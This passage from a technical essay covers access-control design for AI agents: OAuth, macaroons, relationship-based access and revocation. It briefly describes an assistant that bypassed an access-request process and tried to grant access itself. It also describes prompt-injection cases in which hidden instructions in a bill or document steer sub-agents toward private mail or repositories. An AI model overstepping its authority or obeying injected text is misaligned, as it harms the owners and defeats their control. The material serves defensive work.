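2. **Consent.** She logs in on the company's own page, so the assistant never sees her password. The page lists the scopes, and she accepts or refuses.
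3. **Token.** The server sends her browser back to the assistant with a code, which the assistant exchanges for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens later without asking her.
4. **Check.** The assistant sends the access token with every request for mail. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and that its scopes cover the request.

Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues say in *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* that a service should make this check every time and refuse tokens meant for a different service. They also recommend tokens that work only for a sender who can prove knowledge of a secret, because anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it.

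### Where OAuth gave up patterns

In the third step, the browser carries the code to a return address that the assistant's developer has registered. If the server sent the code to an attacker's address, the attacker might gain access to the owner's mail.

Some servers let developers register a pattern instead of a complete address, so that one pattern could cover several addresses and developers could add extra information to the end of an address. Lodderstedt and colleagues report that pattern matching was harder to implement and manage than exact comparison. Attackers exploited mistakes in both the matching software and the patterns. Even a server that reads a subdomain wildcard correctly trusts every host under that domain, including any that an outsider later takes over.

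The guidance therefore requires servers to compare return addresses exactly, with one exception. If a program receives the code on the user's own computer, its address may contain any port number, since such a program often takes whichever port is free when it starts. This is still a pattern, but only the port number varies, and the address always leads back to the same machine.

OAuth could stop using patterns for programs' return addresses because developers know those addresses in advance, but a mailbox owner can't list messages that nobody has sent yet.

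### What "read mail" covers

The scope `mail.read` covers every message in the mailbox at time t, because it neither lists messages nor sets a condition they must meet. If the hospital emails a letter tonight, the letter joins the covered set C(t) without new consent. Gmail's read-only scope works this way, and Google has no narrower scope for the messages under one label. An access token may last only an hour, but with a refresh token the permission continues until it expires or the owner revokes it.

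A scope can also reach further when the user's own access grows. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that scopes limit what an application may do for a user but don't define what the user may do, which the service decides separately. Suppose a programmer gives an agent a token that covers every repository she can reach and later joins a second project. The agent can then read that project's code too, although neither the token nor its scope has changed.

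Some services let the user grant access by description or by something closer to a list. A programmer who installs an app on GitHub can give it access to all her repositories, including those she creates later, or only to the ones she selects. Google Drive has one scope for all of a user's files and another for only the files that the app created or that she opened or picked with it.

| The user's choice | Something that appears tomorrow |
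|---|---|
| GitHub, all repositories | The app can reach a new repository at once |
| GitHub, selected repositories | The app can't reach a new repository until the user adds it, but it can reach new content in the selected ones |
| Drive, all files | The app can reach a new file at once |
| Drive, files used with the app | The app can reach a new file only if it creates the file or the user opens or picks it |

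Selecting repositories limits which ones an app can access but doesn't fix what they contain, much like a browser extension's list of sites. GitHub is stricter about actions than about resources. If an app's developer wants another kind of permission, such as writing to issues, each owner has to approve it, but an all-repositories installation includes new repositories automatically.

The per-file scope would suit half of the household's job. The assistant could create its own Invoices folder in Drive and save the PDFs there without access to anything else. But it couldn't read the scanned post unless the owner picked each file. Picking four files a week may be tolerable, but a standing grant was supposed to replace this item-by-item approval.

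### Asking for one action on a class of invoices

The mail company could also offer a narrower description. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a format for requests that a scope can't express, such as a transfer of 45 euros to one merchant. A request contains one or more structured objects. Each has a type, and the type determines which other fields the object may contain. The household's assistant might send this one:

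```
{
  "type": "mail_attachments",
  "locations": ["https://mail.example.com/"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["invoice"]
}
```

If the owner agrees, the assistant can read only attachments that the mail service classifies as invoices. The grant is still pattern-scoped, because it will also cover next month's invoices. It excludes the hospital's letters as long as the service classifies them correctly.

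An object covers every combination of the values in its fields. If the assistant added `delete` to the actions and `receipt` to the data types, the object would cover 2 × 2 = 4 permissions, including deleting invoices. An assistant that only needs to read invoices and delete receipts has to send two objects. An object with three actions, four data types and two locations covers 24 combinations, and a person who reads the three lists on a consent screen may not notice some of them.

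The user can also narrow a request while consenting to it. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, an application asks to read a medical record without knowing the record's number. The user picks the record, and the server adds its number to the permission, which then covers only that record. A server could add an end date in the same way.

Under the standard, a server must refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't recognise. If a developer misspells the name of a restriction, the assistant gets an error. A server that ignored unknown fields would instead issue a token without the restriction.

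Each service defines its own types, which makes the format flexible but hard for a general-purpose agent to use. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard has no machine-readable way to describe these types, so developers have to agree on them separately. The draft proposes descriptions that a program can look up and error messages that explain what a request lacks. Both would help an agent that first encounters a service in the middle of a task.

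There is also no standard way to tell whether one request is narrower than another. Permission to write includes permission to read in some services but not in others, so requests can only be compared using the service's own rules. Progent's solver could compare two policies because both used conditions with a fixed meaning. Comparing requests the same way would require someone to define a fixed meaning for every type of request.

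A precise request also doesn't show what a user is entitled to delegate. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant whose job was to file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. The article recommends using Rich Authorization Requests to name one action on one dashboard, but it leaves the organisation to set the limits on delegation and the receiving system to enforce them.

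### Conditions that nobody further down can remove

When an agent with an ordinary OAuth token passes part of a job to another agent, it has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token or hand over its own. A macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets any holder narrow its permissions without contacting the server. Through this process, called attenuation, the holder can pass on a narrower permission but never a wider one.

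A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions and a signature. The service makes the first signature with a secret key K, and each new condition produces a new signature from the previous one:

s₀ = H(K, identifier)

s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)

s₂ = H(s₁, c₂)

H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone with s₁ can add the condition c₂ and calculate s₂. Someone with only s₂ can add a third condition but can't remove c₂, because that would require working back to s₁. The service knows K, so it can recalculate the chain. It accepts a request only if the final signature matches and the request meets every condition.

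Suppose the household wants to check what the dentist has charged this year. The permission passes through three steps:

1. The mail service gives the owner's software a macaroon for reading her mailbox, with the signature s₀.
2. Her software adds the condition "only messages with the label bill" and passes the macaroon to the assistant with s₁.
3. The assistant adds "only messages from the dentist's address" and passes it to a sub-agent with s₂.

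With some invented numbers for the mailbox, their access looks like this:

| Holder | Conditions | Messages within reach today |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's software | None | 12,000 |
| The assistant | Labelled as a bill | 300 |
| The sub-agent | Labelled as a bill, and from the dentist | 4 |

If a bill from the dentist contains a hidden instruction to search for hospital letters, the sub-agent may follow it, but the mail service will refuse the request. The sub-agent can't drop the second condition, because the remaining conditions would no longer match the token's signature. An attacker can't use the assistant's own authority either, as long as the assistant never gives the sub-agent its own copy of the token with s₁.

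For the three covered sets,

C₂(t) ⊆ C₁(t) ⊆ C₀(t)

holds at every moment t. This compares different holders at the same time, and each set can still grow from one day to the next. When the dentist sends another bill and someone labels it, all three sets gain a member. A macaroon therefore prevents a sub-agent from having more than the assistant, but it doesn't prevent the unreviewed part of either grant from growing. A condition with an end time would limit that growth, and the assistant could easily add one for a job that takes a few minutes.

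Attenuation also doesn't limit what several agents do together. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates the purchase to two others, each with a limit of one. Both stay within their limits, and the user gets two items. To prevent this, the system has to keep a shared count, then check it and reserve the item in a single step so that two agents can't both claim the last one.

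Choosing which conditions to add is harder. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with selecting scopes by meaning. A model might choose a scope that is too wide, and the signatures would not prevent this, because they guarantee only that nobody further down the chain widens the scope.

### Folders as relationships

An agent carries a token with it, whereas relationship-based access control keeps the permission in a central record of how people and resources are connected. Software checks this record at each request. The best-known example is Zanzibar, which Google built to decide access for services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube.

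Ibrahim and Li write each fact in such a record as an object, a relation and a subject. The household's might include:

- (Scans, viewer, owner)
- (hospital letter, parent, Scans)

A general rule lets anyone who can view a folder also view whatever has that folder as its parent. To decide whether the owner may open the hospital letter, the system follows the parent relation from the letter to Scans and finds her among the folder's viewers. It can follow the relation through any number of nested folders. When her husband scans another letter into Scans, the software records one new fact, that the letter's parent is Scans, and every viewer of the folder can then view the letter.

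This works like the folder-wide pattern but doesn't match text, so a misplaced asterisk can't cause a mistake and renaming the folder changes nothing. Moving a file still changes who can read it. Adding a viewer to a folder several levels up does too, though this may be less obvious to the person adding the viewer. Decisions depend on the facts recorded at that moment, so the system also has to process the withdrawal of access and the addition of a file in the right order.

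### Adding agents to the record

Companies already have such records for their employees, and Ibrahim and Li propose to reuse them for agents. Their method adds agents, working sessions and delegations to the existing relationships and leaves the rules for people as they are. An agent may then view a folder only if two things are true:

- A chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may view the folder.
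- It has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs, or in a larger part that includes it.

In their example, a developer who can view a project's folder delegates to a planning agent for a limited time, and the planning agent delegates to a second agent that reads documents. The second agent can open the design document because the chain leads back to the developer and the agent has a session in the web department. If any delegation in the chain expires or the session ends, the next access check fails. Nobody has to list the project's documents, and the agent can also open one that a colleague adds later.

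Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system lets an agent use a permission, there is a person with that permission, a valid chain from that person to the agent, and a suitable session. They also prove that the addition does not change people's access. The proof assumes that the existing rules meet certain conditions, for instance that access to a folder extends to its contents.

The three guarantees don't cover the delegation's purpose. In the example, the document reader may only view documents, so it can't read or change the project's code repository, even if a malicious document contains instructions to do so. The basic relations record only that one party may act for another, so this limit has to come from an extra condition on the delegation. A designer who forgot that condition could satisfy the theorem and still let a reading agent use the developer's permission to write. The agent's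 access also grows when the developer gains access to another folder in the same department.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Ibrahim and Li tested the method on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without agents. The average more than doubled because some checks became much slower. Every action has to pass through software that consults the record, because an agent that can reach a file by another route is not checked.

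### A valid token for a forbidden act

The owner's policy, the token and the service's check may each work properly and still allow an action the owner has forbidden. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one approved summary to Alice. The policy correctly records the text and the recipient, but the system issues a token that carries only a general permission to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the service finds a genuine token with the right scope and delivers the message.

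| What the user permitted | The policy | The token | The mail service's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | Recorded | Included | Enforced |
| Only the approved summary | Recorded | Missing | None |
| Only to Alice | Recorded | Missing | None |

The fault is easy to miss because a test of any single part would succeed. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that the parts have to meet together:

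α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of tokens and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) contains every effect those controls allow. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, such as "send this text to this person", and ⟦P⟧ contains everything the policy permits. The condition requires the policy to permit every effect the controls allow. In the example, the controls allow "send the summary to Bob" but the policy does not permit it, so the condition fails even if the agent never sends anything to Bob.

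A system that blocks some permitted messages is less useful, but it doesn't exceed the policy. A designer can therefore fix the example in several places. The token could carry the recipient and the content in a Rich Authorization Request, if the mail service supports them. Otherwise, a program between the agent and the service could hold the general token and forward only messages that match the policy. This works only if the agent can't get the token itself.

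Software can check the condition if the policy and the tool descriptions use a simple enough logic and the descriptions are complete. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts" that list which resources a tool may access, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. Listing too much blocks useful work, and omitting an effect lets the check pass when it should fail. Writing an accurate contract for every tool would be a large task, and developers would have to revise a contract whenever its tool changed. The effort seems most worthwhile for tools that send data out or spend money, where a missing restriction does the most harm.

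### What MCP provides

The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for connections over the web. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional and says that tools running on the user's computer should take credentials from their environment. If a server follows the specification, the agent's application must name that server when it requests a token. The server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and it must not pass the tokens it receives on to other services. This prevents one form of the confused deputy problem, since a token that a user granted for her calendar can't be used to open her files.

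The specification uses scopes for permissions within a server. A server that refuses a request should name the scopes the request needs, such as `files:read`. If the first refusal names none, the application asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the scopes required for basic use, so how broad the first grant is depends on how carefully the server's developers wrote the list.

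An application can request further scopes as the work goes on. To avoid losing earlier permissions, it asks for the old and new scopes together:

S(n + 1) = S(n) ∪ N(n),

where S(n) is the set of scopes it has already requested and N(n) the set needed for the next operation. The union never removes anything. If the assistant needs `files:read` in April, `files:write` in May and `mail.send` in June from the same server, by June it will have requested all three, even if it needed to write files only once. The specification also tells applications to request only necessary scopes, but this procedure has no step for giving one up. An application that wanted to shed old permissions would have to do so separately.

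The Model Context Protocol specification does not build on Rich Authorization Requests, although developers can add optional extensions. Its scopes are just names, so one server may use `files:read` for a single folder and another for a whole drive, and both would comply. Servers must recognise when a broader scope includes a narrower one, but their developers decide what each scope covers, whether it includes files that don't exist yet, and how the consent page explains this.

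### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the US standards institute whose guides defined attribute-based access control, began a project on these questions in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper invited comments and set no rules. It received about 650 replies, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The same article quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as saying that standards are normally much more mature when the institute starts this kind of work.

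Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the design principles NIST published in October. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from its user's and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also separate the part of a system that decides what an agent will try from the part that decides what it may do. Ibrahim and Li's design and Claude Code's permission rules make the same separation.

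NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide. An earlier post from August names some existing standards that could help. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on the post, they include Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens, which carry information about a permission along a chain of calls.

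As an alternative to frequent approval requests, the same post mentions a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance and that limits what the agent may do. This would mean fewer prompts, but the plan would still have to describe future actions. For the household, somebody would have to decide whether the plan covers "the Scans folder" or "ordinary bills", and the mail and storage services would have to be able to enforce the difference.

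## Ending a grant by expiry or revocation

When hospital letters start to arrive in June, the owner of the Scans folder decides that the assistant should stop. She may want it to never open the folder again, to skip the letters, or to drop what it is doing now. Each requires a different action, and some leave part of the assistant's access in place.

### Five ways to stop an agent

- She can let the grant expire, if it has an end date, by not renewing it.
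- She can delete it before it would have ended, which is revocation in the ordinary sense.
- She can narrow it, for example from everything in Scans to PDFs from the electricity company.
- She can exclude one member, such as a single hospital letter, and leave the rest of the grant as it is.
- She can cancel work already begun, such as a job that sends April's bills to an accountant, without changing the grant.

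| | New requests | Tokens already issued | Sub-agents | Queued actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Fail after the end date | Fail too, if they end no later than the grant | Lose access too, if their tokens have the same end date | May run, unless the service checks the grant again first |
| Deletion | Fail once the deletion takes effect where the check happens | May work until they expire | May keep access until their own tokens expire | May run, unless the service checks again |
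| Narrowing | Fail outside the new description | May keep the old width until they expire | May keep the old width | May run even if the new description excludes them |
| Exclusion | Fail for that letter only | May still open the letter | May still open the letter | May still use the letter |
| Cancellation | Succeed, because the grant is unchanged | Keep working | Stop only if the request reaches them and they comply | Stop only if the service can still cancel them |

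None of the five removes data the agent has already read. If the assistant has copied a diagnosis into its notes, the notes stay until somebody deletes them. Zhou and Zhang say that such data needs separate controls on its later use and release, and that revocation cannot recall information from someone who has already received it.

An owner who wants a complete stop has to cancel the job, delete the grant, and then close the session. If she only cancels the job, the assistant can start it again under the same grant, and a queued email may still go out if she only deletes the grant. Closing the session keeps the text of the letters from remaining in the model's context.

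### Work that continues after a stop

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's work can continue after the agent appears to have been shut down. In the paper's example, an agent has put a message in another service's queue and made a reservation with a provider. Its controller then receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process end. A remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase. Both MCP and A2A (a protocol for passing work between agents) treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out, so a confirmation doesn't prove that everything has stopped.

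Their solution adds a fence to every service that can produce an effect. The fence is a check just before the effect occurs, and it refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn permission. The procedure has four steps:

1. The system records the withdrawal and stops issuing new permissions under the old one.
2. Each service installs its fence.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the fence was in place, and what work it passed to other services.
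4. A verifier checks that the reports are complete and that every handover one service sent matches one that another received. Otherwise a message in transit could be missing from both queues.

The verifier then reports that the old permission can have no further effect, that it still can, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success. In Zhu and Wang's tests, which used no outside providers, an already scheduled action still took effect in two runs with cancellation alone and in one with a recorded withdrawal but no fence. It did not take effect in two runs with both a recorded withdrawal and a fence, or in runs with a restart and with an outdated process. The tests are few, but they show why the check has to come just before the effect. The method can't confirm that a permission can have no further effect on a service that offers no fence, status report or expiry,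 and many ordinary websites may offer none of these.

A purchase with an unknown outcome is harder to resolve. Suppose the owner lets the assistant buy one printer cartridge, the assistant sends the order, and she withdraws the permission after the shop fails to answer in time. As Zhou and Zhang point out, the withdrawal blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the shop completed the first. The system has to ask the shop. Until it gets an answer, it should keep a record of the order, the permission the assistant used, and the fact that the outcome is unknown.

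Not knowing whether the order went through also affects any other agent that shares the limit of one cartridge. If the system assumes that the order failed, another agent may buy a second cartridge. If it keeps the purchase reserved indefinitely, the household may never get one. Reusing the order number for each attempt lets some shops recognise a repeated order, but a shop can prevent duplicates without reporting whether the original went through. Agents make this worse because they may change the plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the order or trying another shop. The new order then has a new number, so no shop can recognise it as a duplicate.

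Either mistake is tolerable with a cartridge because the owner can probably return it. For a flight or a bank transfer, it seems safer to keep the reservation until someone has checked.

### When another grant still covers the resource

People who delete a permission usually expect the access to end. With patterns it may continue, because another description can cover the same resource.

In AC4A, which arranges a calendar's permissions in a tree, an agent can keep its access after the user revokes a permission, because a broader permission may cover the same resource. If an agent may already read all of 2026, AC4A flags a new permission for October 2026 as redundant. But if the user grants October first and the whole year later, both permissions remain. If she then revokes the October permission because she has private appointments that month, the agent can still read them under the permission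 for the year. Sharma and Grossman leave it to the user to manage such overlaps.

Software could warn her. When she removes a grant, the agent loses access to a resource r at time t only if

r ∉ C_h(t) for every remaining grant h,

where C_h(t) is the covered set of h, and h applies to the same agent and action. AC4A could do this with the subtraction it already uses to check requests. It would subtract the remaining permissions from October and tell her which parts the agent can still read.

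Overlaps are harder to notice when the descriptions use different properties. Suppose the household's assistant has one grant for the Scans folder and another for any file labeled "bill". After the owner deletes the folder grant, the assistant can still read the electricity bill in Scans. It can't read the hospital letter unless someone later labels it as a bill. The check is therefore valid only at the moment it runs.

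A lasting exclusion needs a deny rule that overrides every allow rule, as in Claude Code. AC4A's permissions only grant access, so to exclude October 2026, the user has to remove the permission for 2026 and add one for each of the other eleven months.

### Old permissions and new content

A deleted permission can also keep working for a short time because different computers hold different versions of the permission record. Google keeps copies of Zanzibar, its central record of who may use what, in data centres around the world, and some copies may be slightly out of date. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (*Zanzibar*, 2019) designed the system so that its decisions respect the order in which users make changes.

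They call the danger the "new enemy" problem. It can arise in two ways, which in the household would look like this:

- The owner removes the assistant from the people and programs that can view Scans. Her husband then moves a hospital letter into the folder, and the letter takes on the folder's list of viewers. If the check uses the letter's new location but the old list, the assistant can read the letter.
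- The owner removes the assistant from the viewers of one document, and her husband then adds a diagnosis to it. If the check uses the old list, the assistant can read the diagnosis.

In both cases, the assistant gets material that nobody added until after it had lost access.

Zanzibar prevents it with a timestamp called a zookie. When someone changes a document, the application gets a zookie later than all earlier permission changes and stores it with the new version. It sends the zookie with every later request to check access to that version, and Zanzibar must use permission data at least that recent. In symbols,

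T(removal) < T(new content) ≤ T(permission data),

so the data always includes the removal.

Zanzibar could instead use the latest data for every check, but Pang and colleagues rejected this because it would require slow coordination between distant data centres. With zookies, most checks can use a nearby copy of the data. The guarantee protects new content, but an agent might still be able to reopen an old version briefly after losing access. It could already have copied that version while it had permission.

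### Tokens that outlast the grant

If an agent uses OAuth, the service also has to stop accepting the agent's tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request that an application can send to revoke a token. Authorization servers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens. Support for revoking access tokens is recommended but not required, and without it an access token may keep working after its refresh token has been revoked.

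A request to revoke a token has to come from the application that holds it. An owner who no longer trusts her assistant should therefore withdraw access on the mail company's own page instead of relying on the assistant. The server also reports success when the application submits an invalid token, so a successful reply doesn't show that the application submitted the right one.

How soon the revocation takes effect depends on how the mail service checks tokens. Some tokens are only references, and the service checks them with the authorization server each time. Revocation then works almost at once, apart from any delay in passing the change between servers. Other tokens contain everything the service needs to check them offline, which is faster, but an offline check can't detect that the owner has withdrawn the grant. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed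 AI agents* (2026) calls revocation of purely offline tokens extremely hard or even impossible. It suggests tokens that last about five minutes, after which the agent has to renew them and the server can refuse.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a simple limit on how many actions an agent can take after a withdrawal:

rate of actions × (token lifetime + delay in spreading the news).

For an agent that takes 20 actions a minute, and with no extra delay, the results are:

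| Token lifetime | Most actions after withdrawal | Average, if withdrawal comes at a random moment | Renewals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1,200 | 600 | 24 |
| Five minutes | 100 | 50 | 288 |

If each action reads one message, the assistant could read up to 1,200 messages after the owner has told it to stop, or up to 100 with a five-minute token. Each maximum rises by 10 if news of the revocation takes 30 seconds to reach the authorization server. Five-minute tokens greatly reduce the exposure, but they don't protect a sensitive letter that the assistant opens in the first few seconds. Each renewal also briefly delays the agent's work.

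The authorization server could also notify the service directly. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation approved final specifications for sharing security events between systems (OpenID Foundation, 2025). One of them, *OpenID CAEP 1.0*, defines a "session revoked" event that lets the receiving service reduce access for "human or robotic users". The *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) sets out the minimum features for exchanging these events. A service that receives them could still check tokens offline and refuse any that belong to a revoked session. This works only if both companies support the standard and the message arrives.

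*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's tokens and makes her log in again to get new ones. That is appropriate when someone has taken over her account, but it is a poor way to protect a few hospital letters, because every other application that depends on those tokens would lose access too.

### When several people have delegated to one agent

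Suppose the owner's assistant and her husband's tax assistant use the same document agent to read scanned papers, and it passes handwritten pages to another agent. The owner then withdraws her assistant's delegation. If the system stops the document agent and every agent below it, her husband's tax work stops too.

VERA is designed for this problem. Its rule is that an agent loses authority only if every valid chain of delegation leading to it used the withdrawn link. If G is the graph of delegations and e the withdrawn link, the agents that lose authority are

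T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}).

reach(G) contains every agent that a chain connects to a trusted starting point, such as a person or company. In the example, T is empty because the husband's assistant still connects both the document agent and the handwriting agent to a trusted starting point.

In the calendar example, a surviving route was a problem because one user had granted overlapping permissions and forgotten one. VERA treats a surviving route as correct because someone else gave the permission independently. If the owner had created both routes herself, she would have to withdraw both to stop the document agent.

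She would also need to withdraw them in one operation, or at least have the system consider them together. Each withdrawal alone leaves the other route in place and removes no agent, but the two together remove both agents. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four links in random graphs. In about 21% of cases, combining the separate results for each link missed at least one agent that should have lost authority.

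They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then compared ways of handling 1,960 withdrawals of a single link:

| Method | Exactly right | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | None |
| Stop the agent and everything below it | 35.7% | Stops agents with another valid route |
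| Stop only agents within one organisation | 49.0% | Misses agents in other organisations |

VERA's perfect score is expected because its rule also defined the right answer. The simpler methods' errors are more informative. Stopping everything below the withdrawn link wrongly stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid route. VERA also lets another organisation verify the result from signed records without contacting a central server. It rejected all 500 withdrawals with an unauthorised signature and all 260 proofs that left out a delegation. Verification took about 46 milliseconds for a graph of 200 agents and 464 for 2,000, but it runs when a withdrawal arrives, not before every action.

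The workflows were written for the test, so these percentages don't show how often companies would encounter the problem. The rule also assumes that one valid route is enough. If a payment needs approval from two people, losing either should end the permission, and VERA would need a different formula. VERA also doesn't send notice of a withdrawal, so the delays from tokens still apply.

The document agent may also have unfinished work for the owner's assistant. Zhu and Wang argue that this work may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another permission that is sufficient on its own. Otherwise the shared agent could complete the owner's withdrawn job just because it still works for her husband.

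### Grants that end automatically

An owner who has forgotten a grant won't revoke it. Android withdraws permissions from apps that nobody has used for a few months, and Chrome does something similar for websites the user no longer visits. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a system should review an agent's permanent permissions and suggest removing any the agent hasn't used, as cloud services already do.

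Ending unused grants works well for an abandoned assistant but not for the Scans folder. The assistant opens a bill there every week, so the grant never looks unused, even if the owner no longer wants it to cover everything in the folder. A review would have to check which files the assistant needed, not only whether it used the grant. Ending unused grants could also remove a permission that is still needed, such as one used only for the annual tax return.

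A system can also end a grant when the agent has finished the part of the job that required it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which does this for coding agents. In one example, an agent has to carry a change from one file into another, and PORTICO lets it read and edit the second file for that step. Once the relevant tests pass, PORTICO removes this option from the tools the model can see and refuses any attempt to reuse the old permission. Reopening the permission requires a new event from a trusted source, such as approval by a person, and a persuasive explanation from the model isn't enough.

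Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. PORTICO refused all 10 attempts to use a permission after its step had ended, and the other version allowed all 10, which follows almost directly from the design. The more useful result is that agents completed their tasks equally well with both versions, although the test was small. PORTICO also needs a written description of the task and a clear sign that each step is over, but a task such as "File the bills as they come in" has no final step.

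Other grants should end when the reason for trusting the agent no longer holds. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, bases an agent's permissions on evidence such as test results, which counts only while it is valid and applies to current conditions. For example, if a trading agent passed its tests in a calm market and the market then becomes very volatile, the results are still valid but no longer apply. The system might then lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval, or restrict it to making recommendations. New evidence can restore its permissions, up to a maximum set by the owner.

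The system also handles queued actions, by numbering each state of the agent's authority. If it approves an order under number 41 and the trading limit falls before the order leaves the queue, the number becomes 42. The final check then refuses the order, and the agent has to request approval again under the new limit. Shajari tested this only in trading, with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that someone could identify the right evidence for a household assistant. For the Scans grant, the evidence might be that the folder contains only bills and guarantees, and the system would need some way to detect the first hospital letter.

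### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues combine several automatic endings in a proposal they call elastic least privilege. An agent has a small baseline of permissions that it always holds. The owner also sets an envelope, the most it may hold without a change of policy. Within the envelope, the agent can obtain extra permissions on a lease, which ends automatically. They suggest a maximum lease of

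60 minutes / power of the permission,

with illustrative values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent could then keep a permission to read for an hour, a permission to write for 20 minutes and an administrator's permission for less than seven.

Extra permissions also draw on a budget for as long as the agent holds them, whether or not it uses them. The budget refills over time, but if it runs out, the system withdraws every extra permission at once. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, as do repeated requests and permissions that bring the session closer to a forbidden combination. These amounts are visible to the model, which can give up a permission early.

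In their worked example, a coding agent repairs a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then holds permission to read and write for another six at 14 units a minute:

6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

If the agent had taken both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes at 12 units a minute, it would have spent 240 units. The rate of 14 includes a small surcharge for making a second request.

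In a second example, an injected instruction makes the agent request one private repository after another. It obtains eight before the budget is too low for a ninth. The system then combines the remaining requests into one question to the owner, who sees that an agent meant to summarise public issues is requesting 22 private repositories. She doesn't answer, the budget soon runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes. The budget limits how much private code the agent can read, and a separate ban on the dangerous combination stops it from publishing the code.

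Parkinson and colleagues propose this but have not tested how well it works. The examples come from a short simulation whose settings they chose to illustrate the idea. Models might ignore the costs, or save budget by leaving tasks unfinished. Withdrawals also take time to reach every service, so an agent could briefly exceed its limits.

The scheme would only partly fit the household's invoice job. If an agent leases the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline, and the weekly filing would soon qualify. If the owner agreed, the assistant would again have a standing grant with no lease. The system would suggest removing the grant if the assistant stopped using it.

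### The cost of short lifetimes

Software can renew a five-minute token without disturbing anyone, as long as the grant behind it is still in force. When the grant itself expires, a person usually has to decide whether to renew it, so shorter grants mean more prompts. With four new files a week in Scans, the owner's choices over 26 weeks would be:

| How long each grant lasts | Renewal prompts in 26 weeks | New files between prompts |
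|---|---|---|
| One week | 26 | 4 |
| 13 weeks | 2 | 52 |
| No end date | 0 | 104 in the whole period |

Weekly renewal keeps the number of unreviewed files small only if she checks the files before answering each prompt, and the evidence on approval fatigue suggests she may stop doing so. If she misses a prompt, the assistant stops filing, and she may not notice until a supplier sends a reminder about an unpaid bill.

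For a folder that changes slowly, a detailed quarterly prompt may work better than a less detailed weekly one. "Renew access to Scans?" gives the user little to base a decision on. If the prompt also showed that 52 files had arrived since the last approval, six of them from a hospital, the user would have a reason to narrow the grant.
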